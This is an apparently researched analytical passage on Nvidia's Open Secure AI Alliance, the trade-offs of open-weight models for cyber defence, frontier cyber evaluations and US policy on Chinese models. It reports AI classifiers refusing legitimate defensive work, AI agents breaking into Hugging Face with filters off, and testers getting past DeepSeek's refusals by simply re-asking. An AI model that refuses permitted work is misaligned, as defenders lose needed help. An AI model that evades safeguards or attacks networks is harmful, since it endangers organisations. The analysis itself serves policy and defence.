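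### From Nvidia to the Linux Foundation

Nvidia's launch announcement contained a mission, a list of partners and a call to policymakers, but no charter, board or voting procedure for the alliance. Nvidia published the announcement on its company blog and kept the list of members there. Both the press and the alliance's partners treated it as Nvidia's project. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, called it "NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance" in a statement of support on launch day.

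Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, and many alliance members are its customers, suppliers or competitors. Without a charter, a company thinking of contributing code had no assurance beyond Nvidia's goodwill about who could change the code later, who would choose between rival designs, or whether Nvidia could steer the result towards its own products. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, was suspicious of the many new AI security initiatives more generally. He told Muncaster that in many cases their backers were trying to set industry standards before governments could legislate.

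Nvidia had begun sharing the work before it gave up control. On 4 August the alliance published SAFE, its draft scheme for reporting AI security incidents. Staff from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced the draft and invited public comments through GitHub. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* presented the same proposal on the company blog, along with the members' latest software contributions. For about a month, then, the alliance had two hosts in practice, and neither had published rules for it.

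The Linux Foundation announced on 2 September that it was taking over the alliance. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* notes that this formalised an existing role, since the foundation had joined at launch and offered itself as a neutral place where competitors could work together. Techzine reports that the alliance moved because Nvidia wanted it to have a single open home, so that no one vendor would steer it. The Linux Foundation (2026) issued a formal press release on 14 September, which appears to be the latest announcement about how the alliance is run.

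Some of the change is visible on the alliance's website. The foundation now holds the copyright, and its general terms, privacy policy and trademark rules apply. New members enrol through the foundation's system instead of writing to Nvidia. Nvidia can no longer decide alone who joins or what appears under the alliance's name.

The alliance's home page still has no charter and doesn't list board members or fees. Open source projects at such foundations usually publish a charter that sets out who may vote, how they choose leaders and which licence covers contributions. Without one, it is hard to tell whether Nvidia has kept a seat or a veto, who pays for staff, or how the members would settle a dispute. It is also unclear whether the partners who joined under Nvidia had to sign anything when the Linux Foundation took over. The foundation may have settled all this privately, and some gaps are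 understandable in a group that is a few months old. But the members are proposing to collect confidential reports of one another's security failures through SAFE, and a company could reasonably want to know who will read its report before deciding whether to send one.

For now the alliance itself owns little that it could govern. Hugging Face gave Safetensors, its format for storing model weights safely, to the PyTorch Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts. The other contributions are projects that members already ran and presumably still control. A neutral alliance board could recommend these tools or write standards for connecting them, but it couldn't tell Microsoft or Amazon how to develop theirs.

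The Linux Foundation has no chips or models to sell, so it has less reason than Nvidia to favour one vendor, but it isn't neutral on open models. It signed the July letter, and on launch day it urged policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets, in nearly the same words as Nvidia. Both also gave open models more credit for the response to the intrusion than Hugging Face did.

This may be why the transfer didn't immediately bring in the missing laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic were still outside the alliance when The Stack reported the move in September. Both already worked with the Linux Foundation through Akrites, so they are very unlikely to have objected to the new host, and the move didn't change the alliance's case for open models.

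## Do cyber defenders need open models?

The alliance gives five reasons for using open models. It says that providers of closed models refuse legitimate defensive work, that attack data and credentials should stay on the defender's own network, and that open models are good enough for the work. It also argues that dependence on a few suppliers creates single points of failure, and that openness helps defenders more than it helps attackers. NVIDIA concludes that defenders need open models they can run themselves, and that governments should not place "blanket restrictions" on open frontier models.

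The first conclusion is well supported, and it would hold even if openness helped attackers more. The second depends on the claim about attackers, for which the evidence is weak. Nvidia wrote at the launch that the world needs both open and closed models, so the main alternative to its position is trusted access to closed models.

### Refusals and trusted access

Closed providers don't deny that they turn away some legitimate users. Anthropic re-released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models with stricter cyber filters on 30 June, after the US government lifted export controls on them. The Stack quotes the company's warning that "a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier" (a small AI system that detects harmful cyber tasks). Anthropic accepted the stricter filters knowing that many of the blocked requests would probably be harmless.

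Providers can loosen such filters, and Anthropic was already adjusting its rate of false alarms, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). But as models get better at hacking, providers have more reason to be strict. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model past its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A high score is good, but the tests don't measure how often a model refuses permitted work, and models have confused such work with jailbreak attempts before. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

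Trusted access is meant to solve this by checking the customer instead of guessing from the request. OpenAI's programme has several tiers. Individuals verify their identity on a website and companies apply through their OpenAI representative, according to Edge's *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's announcement. Members of the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI released it first to vetted security vendors and researchers. OpenAI has kept this approach for its newest models. It offers the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 only to a small group of approved security users, through a programme called Daybreak, and still monitors their use of it, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports.

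Anthropic started with the makers of important software. Its Project Glasswing gave leading technology developers and cyber security agencies a chance to prepare for Claude Mythos Preview, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. Mythos has found thousands of serious flaws, including some in major operating systems and web browsers. A good argument for starting with software makers is that when the maker of a browser fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who could never have passed a vetting process.

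That argument covers finding flaws but not responding to a break-in. A hospital with an intruder on its network needs someone to read its own logs that night, and patching a browser doesn't meet that need. Vetting also favours companies like CrowdStrike, which have more to show an examiner than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program or a small firm without a security team. Outsiders can't tell how many of these smaller applicants are accepted unless the providers publish the figures.

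Hugging Face's admission to OpenAI's programme supports both sides. On 21 July, in the post taking responsibility for the intrusion, OpenAI announced that it had admitted the company, and it urged other defenders to apply. Evidently a provider can admit a defender quickly when it wants to. But Hugging Face is one of the best-known companies in AI, and it got in only after the break-in, through the firm whose models had caused it, a route few victims will have. OpenAI's approval also covers only OpenAI's models, so a defender who works with several providers has to apply to each.

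Hugging Face may never have applied before July. If so, the lesson is partly to prepare in advance, as the company also advises for open models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Closed providers could get much closer to that by vetting many more people.

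### Keeping attack data in-house

Even a provider that refused no requests would still receive the logs. Many companies won't mind, because they already keep their email, code and backups with cloud firms, and an AI provider bound by a similar contract would be one more supplier among many. Sending logs that contain stolen passwords is also less risky once the team has replaced those passwords.

During an intrusion, though, the team may not yet know which passwords the attacker has stolen. It could try to remove all secrets from the logs before sending them. But at Hugging Face, a simple search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets, so the rest would have gone to the provider.

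Nor did the company know who was attacking it. If it had sent the logs to OpenAI, it would have given the evidence to the firm whose agents were responsible. (OpenAI might then have recognised them some days earlier, so this isn't purely an argument for secrecy.)

Trusted access makes confidentiality harder. Some customers of AI providers can arrange for "zero data retention", under which the provider stores none of their inputs or outputs. According to Edge, OpenAI limits this for its more permissive cyber models when it would otherwise have little view of how people use them. The limit makes sense, because a provider that relaxes its refusals has to watch for abuse in some other way. But a defender who joins the programme to avoid refusals may have to give up some privacy. Running an open-weight model on its own machines lets the defender avoid both the refusals and the loss of privacy.

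Defenders need powerful hardware to run a large open model themselves. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE. Even compressed to four bits each, these take up about 375 gigabytes, while the Nvidia 4090 card on which the Norwegian researchers ran their small models has 24 gigabytes of memory. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a small organisation could respond in the same way, and another answered that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers would be enough. Four of them do have enough memory for this, with 512 gigabytes in total. But a firm that has never bought or tested such machines won't get them running in the middle of an intrusion, so open models leave some defenders out too.

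### How good are open models at cyber tasks?

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Closed models have improved a great deal since July, and the institute has not yet published a test of an open model on its newest and hardest cyber range.

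The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the two kinds of test behind the estimate. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, breaking into websites and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). A technical person without security training could solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest call for more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

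The other test used a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The range, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections. Getting through it takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, when averaged over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models even when it was new.

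Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it alongside closed American models. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US counterpart of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reports. The table adds results for two older closed models from an earlier AISI test.

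| Model | Type | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | June 2026 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models in the Kimi K3 test | Closed | By July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

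Kimi K3's average puts it just above Opus 4.6 and well below Mythos Preview, so it too was roughly five months behind.

A lag of a few months matters because AI cyber capability is growing quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about two to three times as long as the best open models can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. SiliconANGLE's statement that GLM-5.2 "reaches the capabilities" of Fable 5, which it calls a Mythos-class model, doesn't fit these measurements.

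The gap is widest in writing exploits. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measures how close it comes to turning each one into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent and Kimi K3 scored 32. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so with about 20 of the 41 flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has since scored 100 per cent.

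On 1 December the institute published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The institute's staff had always planted a weak route into earlier ranges for the models to find, but they left none in this one. The security firm SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

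GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, which took 42.6 hours and cost $429 at the median. The five hours in the headline was the time of the fastest single run. Both models tried out ideas and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

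According to Thesis9, a setup mistake gave these models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. Nobody was defending the network, and the safeguards that OpenAI applies for the public were off. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed under the same conditions, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar jump between the two models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges there, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any of the very hardest.

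All these tests measure attacks, which makes them less useful to defenders. Finding holes in your own software before an attacker does takes much the same skills as attacking, and the closed models are clearly better at it. But people investigating an intrusion mostly need a model to read logs, decode commands and put events in order. GLM-5.2 did that well enough for Hugging Face, and the small open models in the Norwegian experiment could judge a simple alert. No comparable study shows how much better Astra would have done on these tasks.

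The comparison also overstates how useful closed models are to some defenders, because testers turned off the models' safeguards. Defenders without trusted access get the versions with safeguards on, and when those refuse a request, a weaker model that answers is more useful. The institute adds that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The Linux Foundation argues that several smaller models in a good harness have often beaten larger frontier models, but it didn't say which evaluations it had in mind. A better harness might make up for some of the gap.

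Open models are also cheap. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Low prices help attackers as much as they help defenders with many logs to analyze.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

In June, Anthropic withdrew its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at the US government's request shortly after launching them, and the government also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, SiliconANGLE reports. Companies that had built their defenses on the Anthropic models lost access to them. The models came back within weeks, but with stricter filters. The provider of a closed model can change or retire it at any time, and the AI Security Institute lists stability among the benefits of open-weight models.

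A customer can reduce this risk by paying several closed providers. That would protect it against a fault at one company, but less well against pressure from the US government, which can act on all the leading American laboratories at once.

Open models don't remove the dependence entirely. The strongest in the institute's tests, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, all come from Chinese companies, and American officials have considered discouraging or restricting their use. If thousands of defenders run the same model, they also share its blind spots, including any that its developer put there on purpose.

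A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or stops releasing models. This makes it a good backup for a closed model, but it also means attackers can keep using it.

### Attackers get the same weights

The AI Security Institute points out that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model. Attackers can also remove the model's safeguards.

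When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the institute's testers got past the refusal simply by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a network. To address misuse, Nvidia proposes to "pair openness with strong safeguards", along with rules, testing and quick repairs. The safeguards can't do much once the model is on an attacker's own computer.

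Equal access also doesn't bring equal benefits. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued in September that AI helps attackers more, at least for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his reasoning, which starts from the need for a signal of success when automating a task. An attacker's program can detect success because the exploit works or the planted software connects back to the attacker, but defenders often have no such signal.

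Defenders also have more to lose from mistakes. An attacker loses little when an attack fails, but a bad patch can cut off a company's remote staff and a bad firewall rule can stop its business. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive step and take responsibility for it. Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". He was writing about AI in general, but his argument applies directly to open models, because if both sides receive the same tool on the same day, the side that can automate more of its work gains more from it.

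Patching makes the delay worse. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, also of the NCSC, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI finds more flaws. The surge has arrived. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month this autumn. Every organisation that runs Linux still has to test and install the fixes, and attackers can study each patch to find the flaw it fixes.

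Together, these points make a strong case for releasing dangerous capabilities in stages. Vetted defenders get a new model first and fix what they can before open models catch up. The institute calls this interval preparation time, and it shrinks as the gap between open and closed models narrows. The alliance can welcome the narrowing gap as proof that open models are good enough. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced the same finding in *Import AI 465* with the words "The cyber-eschaton cometh" (the eschaton is the end of the world) (Clark, 2026).

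One good reply from supporters of openness comes from history. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, people worried in the 2000s about Metasploit and similar programs that automated parts of hacking, but defenders adopted them too, and they became standard tools for testing one's own security. The same commentary says, however, that the danger is greatest in the period before defenders adapt, and defenders are in that period now.

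Another reply is that defenders can use AI to remove flaws before anyone exploits them. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, Paul Chichester of the NCSC describes finding weaknesses in government systems that would previously have taken weeks or months to find. This may favour defenders in the long run, because attackers can't use a flaw that everyone has patched. But some of the best evidence that AI helps defenders is the thousands of flaws that Mythos found. Mythos is a closed model that Anthropic first gave to selected partners, so its results don't show that defenders need open models.

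The Linux Foundation relies on a comparison with open source software, where publishing the code lets many people find and fix its bugs. The comparison works for harnesses, which are ordinary software, but less well for weights. Reading billions of numbers doesn't reveal a model's faults the way reading code can. Inspecting the weights also doesn't change what a model can do to other people's software, which is the main worry.

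Nvidia's claim that closed models don't stop determined attackers has better support. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on closed models, though their developer had switched off the filters. Criminals can also buy access to closed models through illegal resellers. But providers of closed models have some control that nobody has over a model running on a criminal's own machine. They can cut off criminal customers they discover, and OpenAI concluded in its August report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face intrusion as unsafe.

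Until this autumn, the argument about criminals was mostly a prediction. In September, and again at the start of November, British officials had seen no rise in attacks to match the large number of newly found flaws. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributes this to attackers combining automated hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Developers built these frameworks for testing one's own defenses. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

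This is the best evidence so far that open models help attackers, but it is hard to tell how much they help. According to Martin, the agency names open models and resold closed ones together, without saying how many attacks used each. It also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that were easy to detect, and that ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Open models seem to be making known kinds of attack cheaper and more frequent. The evidence doesn't support the alliance's claim that openness favours defenders, at least in the short term, and Chismon's argument gives some reason to expect the opposite.

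### Which claims does each conclusion need?

Governments considering whether to restrict open frontier models have to settle these questions, because their decisions affect what attackers can download next year. A company can decide whether to keep an open model ready without settling them. Z.AI has already published GLM-5.2, so attackers gain nothing when another hospital or bank downloads it.

| Claim | For keeping a capable open model ready | For imposing no broad restriction |
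|---|---|---|
| Providers refuse legitimate work | Enough by itself, if the model can do the work | Needed in a stronger form: wider trusted access wouldn't solve the problem |
| Attack data should stay in-house | Also enough by itself, on the same condition | Supports it, though defenders can already use existing open models |
| Open models are good enough | Needed, but only for the task in hand | Needed in a stronger form: defenders also need future, more capable open models |
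| Few suppliers create points of failure | Supports it | Supports it |
| Openness helps defenders more than attackers | Not needed | Needed, or at least that a restriction would cost defenders more than it would cost attackers |

Security teams therefore have a strong reason to keep an open model ready. If a team chooses one now, buys or reserves the hardware and tests the model on logs from an old incident, it will have a second option when a provider refuses to help. It should probably also apply for trusted access to closed models, which are much better at finding flaws. Keeping an open model ready is compatible with wanting governments to stop the release of more dangerous ones.

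The Hugging Face incident isn't enough evidence to reject broad restrictions, although Nvidia used it to argue against them. One defender needed an existing open-weight model for one job, which doesn't show that every future model should be open or that the benefit to defenders would outweigh the harm from attackers with the same weights.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the AI Security Institute's observation that cyber skill increasingly comes from general progress in programming and working independently. Because of this, a broad rule against open models that can hack would also cover many that people want for ordinary programming. It also wouldn't affect the copies that attackers already have. These are reasons to make any restriction narrow, for example by testing each model before its developer releases the weights, but they don't show that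 every release is safe.

What a model can do matters more here than whether it is open. Kimi K3 couldn't take full control of a single target on ExploitBench. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for models that can, for instance, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. The institute's December results support that rating for both Astra models. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. The institute has cautioned that its July estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps, so such a model could take longer to appear. But defenders have yet to patch many known flaws, so they would be unwise to count on a delay.

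## What did the alliance want from governments, and what did its members stand to gain?

When Nvidia launched the alliance, the Trump administration was debating whether to keep American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The alliance asked governments to treat open models as defensive assets, avoid blanket restrictions on them and help pay for shared security tools. Many members would have lost money or access to useful models under a ban. The administration had not imposed one by early December 2026, although in November officials were still looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models.

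### What officials were considering

A week before the launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that support for restricting Chinese models was growing again. Its unnamed sources said parts of the administration had considered four measures in 2025.

| Measure | Who considered it | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, a trade blacklist | Commerce Department | Cut off American access unless the government granted a licence |
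| A public warning about Chinese AI laboratories | National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director | Discouraged companies from using their models |
| An executive order on hosting | White House | Let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce Department | Used powers meant to protect domestic supply chains against Chinese open models |

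Officials who worried that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of them had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and the officials most concerned with national security had become more vocal. Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3, which was cheap and close to the best American models in several areas.

According to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then spent weeks discussing how far to intervene with Scott Bessent, who runs the Treasury, and Howard Lutnick, who runs the Commerce Department. The options included sanctions, a blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

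Officials had two main reasons. They feared a crippling cyberattack and hidden backdoors in Chinese models, and they objected to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, had complained about foreign distillation in an April memo (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In July he accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable this way. A Moonshot executive denied it and credited K3's progress to an original architecture.

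In posts quoted by Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios called distillation vital to open innovation when developers use it legitimately, and condemned only large, covert operations that steal American technology. Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List placement for companies that run such operations. This distinction allowed the administration to support open-weight models while punishing particular Chinese developers. Punishing Moonshot might affect an American company that relied on its models almost as much as banning those models would.

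### Did the closed laboratories want a ban?

David Sacks, who still advised the White House from outside, wrote on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He called them a duopoly, evidently meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he singled out Anthropic on a podcast a few days later. Sacks argued that if officials labelled Chinese models as stolen goods, American developers would stop building on them. He named Thinking Machines, which joined the alliance, and the coding startup Cursor as companies that had built on Chinese models. Both had started from Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data.

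Some anonymous testimony supports Sacks. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, the leading laboratories or their allies proposed banning open-source models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that one OpenAI executive had publicly warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology.

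Both companies publicly took a different position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, and such a government might never publish its most dangerous model. He therefore wanted to stop sales of powerful chips to China, crack down on large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

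An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that the company had not explained how such a framework would treat open models. OpenAI had outlined a framework seven weeks earlier in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposed that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation.

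Sacks's accusation goes further than the public evidence. Neither laboratory openly asked for a ban, and Amodei explicitly rejected one. But both supported measures that would have hurt Chinese competitors. Sanctions for distillation could lead American companies to stop using Moonshot's models, and a testing requirement would bar Chinese developers that did not take part from federal work.

### The letter of 24 July

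On 23 July nearly 200 startups asked the White House not to restrict Chinese models. The next day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The post drew more than 11 million views, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026). Huang was the letter's most visible supporter, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it.

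The 25 original signatories included technology companies, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, Mozilla, and the Linux Foundation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* says that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. This is true only of models they had developed themselves, since Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August on its copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

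The signatories asked policymakers to do four things:

- give startups and researchers more access to computing power;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models;
- deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted rules that leave ordinary distillation alone.

They never mentioned China, although their last two points were plainly a response to what Bessent and Kratsios had said that week. Their argument was mostly economic. They wrote that open weights let a factory or hospital use a cheap model for routine work, keep control of its data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

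Nvidia launched the alliance three days later, and fifteen of the 25 original signatories appear on its current list of members. Both texts contain the sentence "That future is worth building" near the end, so the same people may well have worked on them. (The Decoder gives the alliance more than 230 members, probably by confusing it with the letter, which had 235 signatories on 2 August.)

The letter's signatories were more candid about the dangers than the alliance was. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In the alliance's announcement, NVIDIA wrote that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". Attackers can misuse closed models too, but the alliance did not mention that only open weights are impossible to recall.

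### What the alliance asked for

The alliance mainly asked policymakers to recognise open models, harnesses and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Nvidia did not say what this would change in law, and a regulator could endorse the phrase without changing anything. Recognition might also require regulators to consider the harm to defenders before restricting a model, or allow government agencies to use open models in their own security work.

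The alliance also opposed "blanket restrictions on open frontier AI systems". Read literally, this would not rule out most of the measures under discussion in July, which targeted Chinese companies rather than open models in general. But in practice a rule against Chinese models would have taken the best open models away from American defenders, because the strongest open-weight models in government cyber tests that summer all came from China. The alliance did not say whether it would accept a narrower rule, such as a ban on one developer that had stolen technology or on one model that had failed a safety test.

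Its remaining request was for companies and governments to invest in shared datasets, evaluation frameworks, attack simulators and tools for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Attack simulators let defenders practise against realistic intrusions without endangering a working network. Companies on both sides of the dispute could support this, since Amodei's mandatory tests would need good evaluations and OpenAI had urged the government to invest in AI for cyber defence. Nvidia did not say how much they should invest or which agency should spend the money. Some of it would presumably go to alliance members that build such tools.

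### What the members stood to gain

Axios noted that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open-weight AI. Nvidia is the clearest case, because every additional model people run creates demand for chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are large Nvidia customers, but both want to reduce their dependence on it, partly by building their own chips. Forlini (2026) suggests in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that open models could eventually become Nvidia's main source of customers. In March, Nvidia also announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on developing open models, as 吕 (2026) reported in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

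The alliance tells defenders to run AI on their own infrastructure. To do that, they need to buy or rent hardware, much of which Nvidia sells.

Security vendors have more mixed interests. A vendor can build an open model into its product without paying a closed laboratory for every request or risking a refusal during a customer's emergency. Joining also associates the vendor with a popular cause. But a customer with a capable open model and free tools might buy less from the vendor. CrowdStrike belongs to the alliance and has also done paid work for OpenAI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with both.

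The same restriction would not have hurt every member that develops or hosts models. Mistral, a French company that releases open models, would lose from a rule against all open weights but might gain from one that removed its cheap Chinese competitors. Hugging Face hosts models from developers everywhere and benefits from having as many as possible. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and also rents out computers to run open models, so it earns money whether customers use OpenAI's models or open ones.

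Companies that build products on other developers' models mostly want those models to be cheap. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that a ban would "create an awful precedent" and that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices. Replit signed the letter and is a member of the alliance.

The closed laboratories had just as much at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and good free models would make it harder to charge high prices. Officials had also recently delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which gave the company a reason to oppose government intervention. That may help explain why it signed a letter against restrictions that could have protected it.

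Forlini was "not buying what any of these guys are saying", because everyone who commented had a business interest. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them false. Nvidia, for example, overstated GLM-5.2's role in containing the Hugging Face intrusion but was right that commercial models had refused the forensic work.

The same applies to Anthropic, which profits when customers distrust open weights. Its warning that nobody can withdraw open weights once they are released is still correct, and the companies that signed the letter conceded this against their own interest. Amodei also went against his company's interest when he rejected a ban, though by then he had been publicly accused of wanting one and had a reason to deny it.

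People with no AI model or chip to sell also opposed a ban. Brookings, a think tank, published a commentary arguing that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who had advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Neither was making the alliance's argument about cyber defence.

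### What the government did next

The Decoder writes that after the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration backed away from sanctions and bans and turned to making American models more competitive. The letter and the alliance were part of that outcry, along with the startups' appeal and a good deal of private lobbying, so it is hard to tell how much the alliance contributed. Diplomacy with Beijing gave the administration another reason to wait, and industry officials did not expect tough measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's planned visit in September.

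In August the White House completed a framework under which AI companies voluntarily submit advanced models for review before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt cheaper open models. It did not settle whether American companies could use Chinese models. An expert quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described that question as a separate fight over access and government purchasing, still under negotiation.

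Outsiders could not check the exemption because the White House kept the framework secret. It had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. A developer planning to release a powerful open model therefore had no public rule to consult.

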